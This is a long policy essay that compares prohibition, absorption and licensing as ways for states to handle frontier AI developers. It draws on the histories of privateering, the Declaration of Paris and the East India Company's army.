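# Prohibition, absorption or licensing: state options toward frontier AI developers

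## What prohibition, absorption and licensing mean

Prohibition, absorption and licensing are three ways for a state to deal with private parties that hold a dangerous power. Prohibition ends the private practice. Absorption puts the private holder's assets, people or command under the state. Licensing lets the holder carry on only while it has the state's permission and meets the conditions attached. States have used all three on private armed force. They stopped commissioning privateers, took over the armies of chartered trading companies, and now license military contractors. Governments face a similar choice about the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Comparing the old cases with the new one requires definitions that fit both, because political terms such as "ban", "nationalization" and "voluntary testing" cover very different arrangements.

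### Four kinds of private holder

A privateer was a privately owned armed ship that a state commissioned to capture enemy shipping for profit. The commission, later called a letter of marque, made the captures lawful. Thomson (1994), in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns*, dates the first English privateering commissions to 1243, when Henry III issued them in return for half the proceeds. Privateering gave rulers short of revenue a fighting fleet that other people paid for, and the fleet could be large. The United States commissioned more than 2,500 privateers in its War of Independence, and they took 2,300 British prizes. A pirate might do exactly the same things at sea, but a privateer had the authority of a state that answered for its acts.

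Chartered companies were trading companies that held a state-granted monopoly and, in the cases relevant here, powers to raise troops, make war and govern. The English East India Company's charter of 1661 let it make war or peace with non-Christian rulers, build forts and put people under its rule on trial. According to Thomson, the company's army had about 9,000 sepoys (Indian soldiers) in 1765 and 100,000 by 1782.

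Military contractors are present-day companies that sell armed protection, training or other military services. The standard description comes from the *Montreux Document* (2009), a statement of law and good practice that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Swiss government developed with experts from seventeen states. It covers firms that guard people, convoys and buildings, operate weapons systems, detain prisoners or train local forces. Some of these firms employ well over 10,000 people. Others put armed guards on merchant ships, a trade that grew quickly after Somali piracy surged in 2008. An article in E-International Relations, an online publication on world politics, calls such guards "modern privateers", but the comparison is loose because the guards protect a client's ship and don't capture other ships.

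A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines model weights as the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. The weights are a very large file of numbers. Unlike a warship, the file can be copied while the original stays where it was, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

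The other fact is that training takes a great deal of computing power. Under the California law, a model counts as "frontier" if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need over 3,000 years to do that many, and 20,000 such chips running continuously would need about two months. Few companies can pay for that. Running a finished model on one task takes far less computing power, so a thief who could never have trained the model can still use its weights.

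### The three questions

Three questions are enough to tell the routes apart: whether a private party may still hold the capability, whether the state may hold it, and who owns the assets and gives the orders. "Capability" means the dangerous power itself, such as the power to seize ships, field an army or break into computer networks, not its holder's other business.

| Route | May a private party hold it? | May the state hold it? | Who owns the assets and gives the orders? |
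|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: private-only ban | No | Yes | The state, using means of its own |
| Prohibition: universal ban | No | No | Nobody |
| Absorption of the whole company | Not the absorbed company | Yes | The state, using what it took over |
| Absorption by separation | Not the company that gave it up | Yes | The state for the dangerous part, the company for its ordinary business |
| Licensing | Yes, with permission | Usually | The company owns; it gives the orders within limits the state sets |

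Ownership and the authority to give orders can be in different hands, a point Thomson makes about armed force. A modern state owns its standing army's means of violence and decides on their use, while a pirate did both privately. With privateers, the state decided that force could be used and against whom, but private investors owned the ships. Chartered companies had more latitude, since their charters let them decide on some wars themselves. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly divides the "nationalization" of AI into custody of the systems, authority over their release, control of access and the final right to decide. A government could acquire any one of these without acquiring the company's shares.

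A private-only ban and an absorption can both leave the state as sole holder. After a private-only ban, the private assets go out of use or into some other trade, and the state relies on a state substitute, its own means of doing what the private holder did. For example, the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* of 1856 abolished privateering among the states that accepted it but left their navies free to capture enemy goods. In an absorption, the state takes over the private assets, as the British Crown did with the East India Company's regiments when the Company's rule ended.

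Absorbing one company also does not restrict its competitors. If a government absorbed a single AI developer and three others kept training comparable models, private parties would still have the capability, and the government would need to ban or license the others.

### Measures that resemble each route

A pause differs from a ban in having an end date or a condition that ends it. In September 2026 the American legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a bill that contains both a ban and a pause. According to Cappelletti's Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would pause work on the most advanced systems below that level until a new federal department had written safety rules. The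 pause would then give way to licensing, with developers needing federal approval to deploy those systems. If the rules were never written, the pause would in practice be a ban.

The same bill's ban could be universal or private-only, depending on how a court reads the word "entity." *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says that no "person or entity" could develop or deploy superintelligence. If "entity" includes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, the ban is universal. If it means only companies and other private bodies, the government could build superintelligence itself. According to the summary, the bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements against superintelligence anywhere in the world, which fits the universal reading better.

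Requisition resembles absorption, but it is temporary, while absorption has no set end. A navy that requisitions a merchant ship for a war gives the orders for a time and then returns the ship, which still belongs to its owner throughout. A minority shareholding also differs from absorption, because it gives the state votes and a share of the profits, but those votes by themselves don't let the state replace the directors or tell the engineers what to build. One example is the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel, which the Cairo Review treats as a possible precedent for AI companies. A small stake could still amount to more if it came with a veto over particular decisions, because the state can take command of a company without owning most of its shares.

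More policies resemble licensing than resemble the other two options, partly because the legal term is so broad. The US *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a license to include any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter or "other form of permission", and the text in the *2021 US Code* counts denial, suspension and revocation as parts of licensing. The useful part of this definition is permission that the state can refuse beforehand and withdraw afterwards. A duty to disclose gives the state neither power. Under the California law, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it releases the model, and large developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risk. No official has to approve either document. The state can penalize a false report, but these provisions give it no power to block the release.

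Voluntary testing is even weaker, at least formally. The developer can let a government laboratory examine a model before release, but it can also refuse the examination or ignore the result.

### One practice, several routes

Privateering was a licensed trade for most of its history, though it is often used as the example of prohibition. The American rules of 1812 show how thorough the licensing was. When the U.S. Congress declared war on Britain that June, it authorized the president to issue letters of marque to private armed vessels in whatever form he thought proper. Eight days later, *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods* required applicants to apply in writing and let the president revoke any letter "at pleasure". Privateers usually also had to post a bond, which they could lose if they broke their instructions. The Montreux Document, written about two centuries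 later, recommends bonds for military contractors too, along with operating licenses that expire unless the authorities renew them.

The chartered companies also began with permission. English merchants needed a charter partly because, on the common view of the time, the king's subjects could not trade abroad unless Parliament or the Crown allowed it. Both of the older precedents therefore began as licensing, and states later prohibited or absorbed practices they had themselves authorized. Each case shows a state moving from one route to another rather than choosing one of three rival policies.

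A state can also combine these routes. States that license military contractors still can't put one in charge of a prisoner-of-war camp, because the Geneva Conventions, as the Montreux Document restates them, require the responsible officer to be the state's own. The licensing system therefore includes a narrow ban that applies only to private companies. An AI law could likewise license most models and close a short list of uses to companies.

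A measure's name also does not determine which route it belongs to. The practical test for a "voluntary" scheme is what happens to a company that declines. If it can release its model anyway and lose nothing, the scheme is voluntary. If officials signal that a company that refuses will lose its government contracts or face an order restricting its product, the company effectively needs the government's consent. The scheme then works as a license, without the published criteria and rights of appeal that a statute could provide. The American release controls of 2026 raise this problem. The Cairo Review describes a June executive order that rejects licensing in favor of voluntary early access, and a practice that was already coming to resemble informal review before release. Licensing schemes can be mislabeled too. A scheme is little more than a register if the authorities grant a license to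 every applicant, and it is a ban if nobody can meet the conditions.

### One model under each route

Suppose a company called Calder has trained a model that can break into most of the world's computer networks. Calder employs 2,000 people, keeps the weights in two data centers, and makes its money by selling the same model to businesses as a programming assistant.

Under a private-only ban, Calder has to delete the weights, or retrain the model until it can no longer do the damage and prove this to an inspector. The company survives and sells whatever is left. Its staff keep their jobs but may not rebuild the forbidden ability. The state's intelligence agency may train its own intruding model, and will probably try to hire some of the same engineers. If the agency takes a copy of Calder's weights before they are deleted, the measure has become an absorption, even if it was enacted as a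 ban.

A universal ban treats Calder the same way and also closes the agency's program. Someone then has to check the agency's computers along with the company's, which is awkward when the agency keeps its work secret. The engineers still know how they built the model, so the ban has to cover rebuilding it as well as possessing it.

If the state absorbs all of Calder, the weights, data centers and programming business become public property, most likely with compensation for the shareholders. Officials appoint the management. The staff now work for the state, but the transfer doesn't stop them from resigning, and the model may not stay at the frontier for long without the people who understand it. The ability to break into networks remains intact, and the government directs its use.

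Separation is less gentle than it looks. The state would take the intruding model, and perhaps the sixty people who know it best, and Calder would go on selling its programming assistant. But the assistant and the intruding model are the same model, because skill at finding flaws in software is useful to programmers too. Calder would have to train a second, weaker model before it had an ordinary business to keep.

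With a license, Calder keeps its model, staff and customers. It may offer the intrusion ability only to clients the state has vetted, such as banks testing their own defenses, and it must log every use, admit inspectors, post a bond and reapply each year. Revoking the license is the hard case. *A Few More Sovereignties*, The Laboratorium's short review of Thomson's book, points out that privateers tended to turn pirate once a war was over. Their commissions had lapsed, but the owners still had the ships and guns. Calder would still have the weights. A license for such a model therefore has to specify from the start whether revocation means deleting the weights, storing them under seal, or handing them to the state, which would amount to absorption.

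## How states abolished privateering

The letter of marque began as a remedy for medieval merchants. A trader who had lost goods to foreign pirates, or whose foreign debtor would not pay, could ask his ruler for a letter allowing him to recover the loss from the offender's compatriots. By the eighteenth century the letter had become a general wartime license to raid enemy trade. *Commerce and Crime*, a draft study of British and French raiding by Gathmann and Hillmann, counts nearly 7,000 privateering ships that left Britain alone between 1702 and 1783. By 1907 almost every naval power had renounced privateering. They could do so fairly easily because a privateer needed the state at both the start and the end of a voyage.

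### From commission to prize money

The American privateering rules for the War of 1812 drew on centuries of European practice. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh (2015), in *Privateers! Their History and Future*, describe how these rules worked, from the first application to the last payment.

An owner first obtained a privateering commission, which courts around the world recognized. If a British warship took his vessel, the crew had the same rights as captured US Navy sailors.

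The owner's bond was $5,000 for a crew of fewer than 150 men and $10,000 for a larger one. At least two people with no financial stake in the ship had to act as sureties, promising to pay the bond if he did not. Fitting out a typical privateer cost about $25,000, so even the smaller bond put a further fifth of that sum at risk. A court could also sell the ship to pay for wrongs its crew had done.

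The commission limited which ships a privateer could attack. American privateers had to respect neutral ships and property, and British letters of marque specified the nations whose ships the holder could take.

After a capture, the privateer's captain put some of his men aboard the prize to sail it to a friendly port. Nobody could touch the cargo until a prize court, which ruled on captures at sea, had heard the case. The captor had to prove that the ship belonged to the enemy, using the ship's papers and the answers of its officers, crew and passengers. If he succeeded, the court condemned the ship as lawful prize and ordered an auction. If he had seized it without good cause, the court could make the privateer's owners compensate the victims. A court threw out the first two American captures of the War of 1812 because the captains of the captured ships had not yet had a chance to learn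 of the war.

Taxes, duties and auctioneers' fees typically took half the value of a prize. The owners usually kept half of what remained, and the captain and crew divided the rest by shares. On the Baltimore privateer *Comet*, Captain Boyle held sixteen shares, an able seaman held two and a novice held one. When the *Comet* captured the British ship *Hopewell* in 1812, an able seaman received $210.78, about seven months' ordinary wages, and Boyle received $1,686.24.

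Privateering therefore depended on two official acts, the commission at the start and the court's judgment at the end. A crew without them had committed piracy and could not lawfully sell its cargo.

### What regulation could not fix

A bond restrains a privateer's owner only if the guarantors can pay. During the Seven Years' War (1756–63), after complaints that small British privateers were robbing neutral ships, Britain set a minimum ship size and required proper security. The reform kept out the operators with the least to lose but did not change the profit motive.

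Privateer owners made money by capturing ships, while the government wanted the enemy to lose them, and these aims conflicted when privateers took ransom. A privateer short of men, or far from a friendly port, could release a captured ship in return for its captain's written promise of payment. Boyle did this at least four times, for $5,000 each. The arrangement suited both parties, but the ransomed ship went on carrying enemy cargo. Britain outlawed ransom in 1782, but its merchants kept paying because foreign courts enforced the promises. The United States outlawed it in 1813. That year Congress also offered privateers half the value of any armed British vessel they burned or sank, and by 1814 it had raised the reward for each prisoner from $20 to $100. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh conclude that such payments made privateers increasingly like government contractors.

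Privateers also competed with the navy for sailors. British privateers offered higher wages and better conditions than the Royal Navy, and the law protected their crews from impressment, the navy's practice of seizing men for service. The navy ran short of experienced seamen, and its men sometimes fought armed battles with privateersmen over recruits.

Regulation also failed to stop privateers from drifting into piracy. The naval historian Michael Crawford describes how privateering and piracy spread together during the Latin American wars of independence, with American citizens joining attacks on nations at peace with the United States. Peace societies in Massachusetts and Ohio petitioned Congress in 1819 and 1820 to abolish privateering, but Congress did not. Governments had tolerated most of these abuses for generations, so the abuses alone can't explain why abolition came in 1856.

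### The Declaration of Paris

The occasion for abolishing privateering was the Crimean War, in which Britain and France fought Russia as allies but followed opposite rules on captures at sea. The British foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, explained the difficulty to the House of Lords in May 1856, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament. The French spared enemy goods on neutral ships but confiscated neutral goods on enemy ships, and the British did the reverse. With both fleets at sea, neutrals would have faced both kinds of confiscation, so each ally gave up its own kind for the length of the war. Queen Victoria's declaration of 1854, which a speaker read out in an 1862 debate recorded in Hansard, added that she did not at present intend to issue letters of marque.

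On 16 April 1856 Britain, France, Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire made these concessions permanent in the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, usually called the Declaration of Paris. The first of its four rules is "Privateering is, and remains, abolished." The second protects enemy goods on neutral ships, and the third protects neutral goods on enemy ships. Both rules exclude contraband, meaning goods that help an enemy fight. The fourth makes a blockade binding only if the blockading force is strong enough to keep ships from the coast.

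A state had to accept all four rules or none. Spain and Mexico wanted the protections for trade but also the right to commission privateers, and they stayed out until they accepted all four rules in 1908 and 1909. Other states could join simply by acceding. Crawford counts 45 that did, while *Paris Declaration, 1856*, in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, lists 65 parties in all.

The Declaration binds its parties only toward one another. If Britain had gone to war with a state that had not joined, both could lawfully have commissioned privateers.

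The Declaration provides for no inspectors, penalties or tribunal. To carry out the ban at home, a government only had to stop issuing commissions, since privateering was illegal without one. Most AI developers, by contrast, can sell their models without any such document. The ban also affected states outside the Declaration. Lemnitzer (2013), in *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'*, argues that the Declaration ended privateering by closing most of the world's ports to it. A raider far from home needed somewhere to take on supplies and dispose of its prizes. During the American Revolution, for example, Benjamin Franklin judged prizes from Paris that American privateers had brought to foreign ports. The Declaration's four rules don't mention ports, so this part of the ban depended on how each party behaved when it was neutral in someone else's war.

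### Why the powers agreed

For centuries Britain had claimed wide powers to interfere with neutral trade in wartime. Lemnitzer argues that it gave up a large part of them in 1856 in return for the abolition of privateering. Lemnitzer considers privateering the linchpin of American strategy for a war with Britain, which looked possible that year. According to Lemnitzer's 2014 chapter *'Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us'* ("Brother Jonathan" was a nickname for the United States), the danger of war persuaded the British government to consider granting neutral rights permanently if the Americans accepted a ban. British ministers told the French, who then proposed a treaty for many states at the peace congress. Hattendorf (2015), reviewing Lemnitzer's book *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*, explains why privateering mattered so much to American strategy. Britain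 and the United States had the two largest merchant fleets in the world, but the United States had a weak navy, so its main weapon against British trade was merchant ships that it could convert to privateers.

The surviving correspondence is consistent with the British government knowing it was giving something up. Five days before the signing, Clarendon asked the French foreign minister, Walewski, for the draft by seven that evening so that the prime minister, Palmerston, could check the wording. He warned that they were making permanent a principle "to which all the English lawyers are opposed".

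Clarendon's speech in May, however, suggests that Britain gave up less than it seems. He told the Lords that Britain had been the only power still upholding the right to seize enemy goods on neutral ships, and that every other maritime power would have opposed it if it had continued. American shipping had grown from about 1 million tons in 1812 to 5.3 million, and he doubted that the Americans would submit to British searches again. Clarendon was defending the treaty, so he had reason to play down what Britain had conceded. But if he was even partly right, Britain traded away a power that it could no longer use freely.

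Other members of Parliament thought Britain had given up far too much. In an 1857 debate recorded in Hansard, they predicted that in wartime British merchants would move their cargoes to neutral ships to avoid capture, leaving British ships idle in port. They also feared that an enemy could keep trading under neutral flags and would have no reason to make peace. Yet one critic, the member for the City of London, conceded that breaking Britain's word would not improve matters. In 1875 a member moved that Britain withdraw, and the House set the motion aside by 261 votes to 36. In *General Schenck to Mr. Fish*, the American minister in London cautioned that a direct vote would have shown much more support for withdrawal. Britain stayed in, and the objections did not reopen the question of privateers alone, partly because the all-or-nothing rule meant that a government wanting its old powers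 over neutral trade would have had to leave the whole Declaration.

The other signatories had less at stake. Hattendorf notes that most countries had largely forgotten privateering as a weapon by then. By signing, they gave up little and gained protection for their trade whenever they were neutral.

Hillmann and Gathmann (2011) offer a second explanation, based on merchants' incentives, in *Overseas Trade and the Decline of Privateering*. They assembled data on 2,483 British privateering cruises from 1689 to 1815 and found that the business was popular, profitable and seriously damaging to enemy trade, which makes its decline harder to explain. They attribute the decline to opportunity cost, the value of the alternative use a shipowner gives up. A ship that spent six months hunting prizes couldn't carry sugar during that time. As overseas trade expanded, the forgone cargoes became worth more,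 and merchants gradually turned away from privateering.

This is good evidence about why fewer owners volunteered, but the data cover only Britain and end four decades before the Declaration. The same logic also implies that the decline could reverse. When a war shuts down ordinary trade, idle ships and sailors cost little to employ, and Gathmann and Hillmann's earlier draft suggests that French merchants were in this position in the eighteenth century. Growing trade can therefore reduce privateering in most years but leave a government free to revive it when war halts trade. A ban removes that option, which is presumably why Britain wanted one even though its own merchants were losing interest in privateering.

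The third explanation is the growth of navies. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh point out that the US Navy had only eight seaworthy ships when the War of 1812 began, while the first privateers were at sea within weeks. Better tax systems later paid for permanent navies, and it became harder to match specialized warships by adding a few guns to a merchant vessel. Hillmann and Gathmann also give naval power about as much weight as trade.

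The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Britain had the world's strongest navy long before 1815, yet it kept commissioning privateers throughout that period. Having a navy that could replace privateers made abolition possible but not necessary. Technology had not made privateering obsolete by 1856 either, since most merchant ships still used sails and the British government still feared American raiders. Trade and navies explain why many states could accept a ban by then. Lemnitzer's bargain better explains why they adopted one in April 1856 and why it was tied to neutral rights.

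### The American refusal

The bargain failed to win over the United States, the country it was aimed at. President Franklin Pierce had already given the American objection in 1854, when Prussia suggested that all countries renounce privateering. If both sides in a war gave up privateers, the side with the larger navy could still capture merchant ships with its warships. A country with many merchant ships and few warships, such as the United States, could do little in return unless it built a large navy. Secretary of State William Marcy called large permanent forces expensive and "dangerous to civil liberty".

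Marcy proposed an amendment to the Declaration in July 1856. The United States would accept the end of privateering if warships also had to leave the private property of enemy citizens alone, except for contraband. This would have extended the ban on capturing such property at sea from privateers to navies. Crawford reports that France, Prussia, the Netherlands and Italy supported the amendment, and Hattendorf writes that a campaign by the merchants of Bremen nearly isolated Britain. Britain resisted because it wanted its warships to keep the power of capture. Before Britain replied, a new American president, James Buchanan, suspended the talks because the amendment did not protect American ports from blockade.

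The American refusal to join the ban closely fits the naval explanation that a state without a substitute would not give up the private force it depended on. It also shows that a ban can last for decades with a major power outside it. The hardest test would have been another war between Britain and the United States, but none came, so nobody found out whether American privateers could have done serious damage from their home ports alone.

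### The offer of 1861

The United States changed its position within days of the outbreak of the Civil War. On 17 April 1861 the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, announced that his government would issue letters of marque against Northern shipping. Secretary of State William Seward then offered to join the Declaration without Marcy's amendment. He hoped the European powers would treat the Southern states as still part of the Union, so that the American signature would bind them and Southern privateers would have no lawful commission.

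Britain and France agreed to American accession, but Britain added that its agreement would have no bearing on the Civil War. Lord Russell, the foreign secretary, later explained that the Confederacy was not a party and could therefore commission privateers. Seward withdrew the offer. Joining had become attractive to the United States when its enemy took up privateering, but by then it was too late to help, because an American signature could not bind an opponent that other governments regarded as a separate belligerent.

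The American Civil War was the first major war under the Declaration's rules, though *The Declaration of Paris and the American Civil War*, another chapter of Lemnitzer's book, points out that neither side had signed it. Britain nevertheless closed its ports to both sides' prizes in June 1861. Confederate privateering soon faded, as Lemnitzer's argument about ports would predict, but the Union navy was also blockading Confederate harbors, and it is hard to separate the two effects. The South then did its worst damage with a few naval cruisers, which the ban on privateers did not cover and which drove much of the Union's merchant fleet from the seas.

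The United States did not join the Declaration but acted much as if it had. It promised to respect the Declaration's principles during the Civil War and again in its war with Spain in 1898. Congress authorized privateers in 1863, as a threat to stop British shipyards from building Confederate warships, but the government never commissioned any. It had last commissioned privateers in the War of 1812.

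### Merchant ships under naval command

The Declaration abolished privateering without defining it. Governments still wanted fast merchant ships in wartime, and a state that armed one and sent it raiding could claim it was now a warship. The Second Hague Peace Conference of 1907 wrote rules for such conversions. A converted ship had to be under the state's direct authority, immediate control and responsibility. A commissioned naval officer had to command it, the crew had to be under naval discipline, and the government had to announce the conversion in its public list of warships.

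Under these conditions, whether a ship could raid enemy trade depended on who gave the orders and who answered for the results. Conversion, which might otherwise have been a way to evade the ban, became close to absorption, or to requisition if the ship later went back to its owner. Governments failed to close one gap at a naval conference in London in 1908–09, where they could not agree whether a ship might convert on the high seas or only in its own country's waters. If conversion at sea was lawful, a ship could leave a neutral port as a trader and become a warship once it was out of sight.

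Profit distinguished privateers from navies less reliably, because naval crews earned prize money too. Marcy made this point in 1856, when critics complained that privateering encouraged greed. The United States did not abolish prize money for its navy until 1899.

Nearly every other naval power ratified the 1907 conversion rules, but the United States again declined. By then its navy was large and its merchant fleet had shrunk, so its original reason for refusing no longer applied. Naval strategists such as Alfred Thayer Mahan wanted to keep the right to capture enemy trade. The American delegates still held to Marcy's position and asked the conference to protect private property from warships as well. Twenty-one of the forty-four states voted in favor, and eleven, including Britain, France, Russia and Japan, voted against. The proposal failed, and the American delegates would not sign the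 conversion rules without it.

The United States did not give up privateering in law until 1961, when it ratified a United Nations convention that used the Hague definition of a warship. According to Crawford, nobody remarked on this. The country had already ended its long campaign for the safety of private property at sea on 7 December 1941, when it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japanese shipping. In the two world wars, submarines under naval command sank merchant ships on a scale that no privateer had approached.

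## How states took over company armies

A government could end privateering by issuing no more commissions, after which the ships went back to carrying cargo. Britain could not disband the East India Company's army without giving up territory. By the mid-1850s the Company governed two thirds of the Indian subcontinent, and Britain held that land largely through the Company's troops. Britain took over the army instead, but not until 1858. Over the previous ninety-one years, the state had acquired a share of the Company's revenue, then control of its political decisions, then legal title to its lands.

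### Money first, then command

In 1765 the Company obtained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, India's richest province, and the next year a House of Commons committee began to investigate it. According to Thomson, the Company's critics argued that a British subject could acquire territory only on behalf of the nation, while the Company answered that it was merely a tenant, collecting the revenues under a grant from the Mughal emperor and paying him rent. Parliament left the question of sovereignty open and settled for £400,000 a year from the Company, for two years from 1767 and then for five more. The Company kept its land, troops and trade monopoly. The Treasury now profited from the conquests but had no say in how the Company ran them.

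After a banking crisis in 1772, lenders grew reluctant to extend the Company's credit, and by 1773 it could no longer pay the £400,000 it owed each year. It had to borrow £1.4 million from the government. Leading British figures saw the Company as "too big to fail" in these years, according to *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), which compares the chartered companies with today's private space industry. In return for the loan, the Regulating Act of 1773 put a governor-general appointed by the government in charge where the Company was acting like a sovereign, but the Company kept its charter, army and trade. When ministers also proposed to stop it from sending its own costly commission of supervision to India, it complained that they were violating its property rights. They replied that the purpose of all property was "the good of the community".

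A more direct attempt, the India Bill of 1783, would have replaced the Company's government with a council chosen by the ministry. The Company again argued that its territories were its own property, although the British government had spent an enormous sum on naval and military operations to protect them. The House of Lords rejected the bill, and the ministry fell.

In 1784 Parliament passed a milder measure, with the Company's consent, that proved the more important of the two. It set up a Board of Control of six privy councillors appointed by the king. The Board could approve or issue orders, in the Company's name, on all matters of civil and military government in India, but it had no authority over commerce. The Company therefore still owned the army, paid it and chose its officers, while ministers in London could decide what it was used for. Thomson calls the Board's president "essentially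 a new Secretary of State".

### From trading company to government agent

The Board's power did not settle who was sovereign in India. Thomson distinguishes four kinds of Company rule. In Bombay the Company governed under the English Crown, to which Portugal had ceded the town. In Madras it held grants from Indian rulers, who received revenue in return. In the Carnatic an Indian prince was the legal ruler, but the Company could remove him at will. In Bengal the Company ruled by conquest. The confusion suited both sides in Britain, because the Company feared that a formal claim by the Crown would invite more interference and ministers were unwilling to attack the Company's legal rights. But Lord Cornwallis complained in 1786 that it caused difficulties "in all negotiations with foreign nations", because British diplomats bargaining with France or the Netherlands could not say exactly whose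 territory they were discussing.

The Company's charter came up for renewal every twenty years, which let Parliament change its terms regularly. In 1813 Parliament renewed the charter but declared the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over the Company's territories. France and the Netherlands acknowledged British sovereignty in India the following year. Parliament also opened the India trade to other British merchants, but the Company kept its monopoly on the tea and China trade and continued to administer the lands that now formally belonged to the Crown.

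In 1833 Parliament ended the Company's remaining monopoly and told it to wind up its commercial business. According to an account of British India on The Victorian Web, a website on nineteenth-century history, the Company then governed as a trustee for the Crown, under the Board of Control. Parliament had removed the Company's ordinary business instead of its army. The shareholders had little reason to object, since the same legislation secured their dividend, which now came from Indian taxes rather than trade.

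When the charter next expired, in 1853, Parliament let the Company keep governing India only until Parliament should "otherwise provide". It also opened civil service posts in India to competitive examination, so the directors could no longer hand them out, though they could still appoint army officers.

### What moved in 1858

In 1857 Indian soldiers of the Bengal army rebelled, and civilians and local rulers across northern India joined them. The British suppressed the revolt and then ended Company rule. The UK Parliament's *An Act for the better Government of India*, passed in August 1858, transferred the following to the Crown:

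- **Territory and powers.** The Crown received all the Company's territories and governing powers. A secretary of state replaced both the Company's directors and the Board of Control, with a fifteen-member council to advise him.
- **Property and obligations.** Land, money, stores and records moved, and so did the benefit of every contract. The Company's treaties now bound the Crown, and creditors could sue the secretary of state in its place.
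- **Troops and staff.** The Company's military and naval forces became the Crown's, with the same pay, pensions, terms of service and territorial limits as before. Civil officials in India kept their posts.

The Company kept its capital stock and its right to the dividend. The Act cut its board to six directors and freed the Company from nearly all claims arising from its past. It survived as an office for paying shareholders until it was dissolved in 1874.

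Parliament charged the dividend, the Company's debts and the army's pay to the revenues of India. Indian taxpayers thus paid for the change of ownership, and for a garrison whose purpose after 1857 was partly to keep them under control. Although the government had directed the Company since 1784, it still needed the Company's former managers to run India. The directors chose seven members of the first council, and most of the council's members had to have lived or served in India for at least ten years.

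When the Crown absorbed the Company's army, Parliament did not automatically gain control of it. The British army at home depended on an annual act and annual votes of money. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Papers moved for*, a speaker objected that about 100,000 British troops paid from Indian revenues would be independent of the House of Commons. The 1858 Act partly answered this objection by requiring ministers to inform Parliament within about three months if they ordered hostilities in India. It also barred them from spending Indian revenues on operations beyond the frontier without the consent of both Houses, except to repel an invasion or in another sudden emergency.

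### The soldiers' protest

The Company's army was among the largest in the world. The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* puts it at 250,000 men, and a table on The Victorian Web lists 235,684 Indian and 13,715 European troops in 1845. The Crown took over only part of it intact. According to Hansard, Sir Charles Wood, the secretary of state for India, told the Commons in 1860 that 59 of the Bengal Native Army's 74 regular regiments had disappeared. The Madras and Bombay armies had mostly held together.

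The Company's European troops, who had just helped to put down the revolt, caused the trouble over the transfer itself. On 1 November 1858 the governor-general, Lord Canning, read out the Queen's proclamation at Allahabad and congratulated the Company's European cavalry on becoming part of the royal forces. Brereton points out in *The White Mutiny* that this was premature, because a royal commission was still debating the terms.

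The soldiers considered the transfer a new enlistment, so they wanted either their discharge or the bounty, a cash payment that recruits normally received for joining. The government offered neither. Some units refused to parade, and one cavalry regiment would do only guard and barrack duties. In July 1859 Wood told the Commons that the men's claim was "totally unfounded" and that they had forgotten their oath (Hansard). One soldier, shown the wording of the oath by an officer, admitted that he had no cause for complaint.

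Wood had a strong case on the text of the 1858 Act, under which the men owed the Crown the same service, on the same conditions, as they had owed the Company. But the government gave way, offering the men their discharge and crediting those who stayed with two years' service. More than 10,000 left and just over 11,000 remained, so the Crown lost about half of the European force it had acquired. A later general order in The Gazette followed the soldiers' argument almost entirely. It directed commanders to find out the men's wishes and authorized a bounty for those who volunteered to transfer.

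These numbers overstate how many men objected to the Crown as an employer. The discharge came with a free passage home, which must have appealed to soldiers who had just fought a long campaign, and 2,809 of those who took it later joined the British Army. Even so, more than 7,000 trained men did not come back. *White mutiny*, Stanley's thesis on the Bengal European regiments, traces the protest to the soldiers' own customs and popular ideas about rights. They formed a community with different expectations from the Queen's army, which had wanted to suppress their force. Their pay and pensions could be carried over by statute, but not their sense of belonging to the same service. The officers' complaints lasted longer, and a speaker in Hansard described discontent among them from 1860 to 1865.

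The state had unusual power over these soldiers, who had sworn an oath and could be court-martialed, but it still could not keep half of them. Engineers at a nationalized AI company would be freer to leave.

### Virginia, the Dutch company and Hudson's Bay

The state took over other chartered companies more quickly. The Virginia Company received its license from James I in 1606 to settle a stretch of the American coast that Spain claimed. According to Thomson, the king wanted a royal colony "under the guise of a private venture", with revenue that Parliament could not control. Many of the company's leaders wanted a freer government. By 1618 they had won the colonists a parliament, and in 1621 they drafted a charter more liberal than England's constitution. The king imprisoned the head of the company. When its members then voted down the king's candidates for treasurer, he decided to revoke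 the company's charter, and in 1624 Virginia became a royal province.

The king absorbed the company eighteen years after it was first licensed. He acted because of the colony's politics. The company did not yet have a large army or an income that anyone in London depended on, so it had little to resist him with.

The Dutch East India Company was much harder for its government to discipline, because the same people ran both. A pamphlet of 1622 complained that shareholders who took a grievance to the town magistrates, the admiralties or the national assembly found the company's directors sitting there. Reform failed repeatedly. Over the eighteenth century the company declined because of corruption among its employees, shrinking trade between Asian ports and the cost of governing its possessions. Marcuzzi and Terzi date its nationalization to 1795, when it was effectively bankrupt, and Thomson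 dates its dissolution to 1796. The new revolutionary Dutch state took over its territories and debts. Because the Dutch waited until the company failed, they avoided a fight with it but had to pay for its losses.

The Hudson's Bay Company is the clearest case of separation. Its charter of 1670 gave it trading and governing rights over lands that came to cover a twelfth of the earth's surface, and for most of two centuries no British government wanted to take them back. In return, the company owed the monarch two elks and two black beavers at each royal visit. In the mid-eighteenth century, some people in Britain thought the land fit only for convicts. The company was useful to the state because its presence blocked first French and then American expansion.

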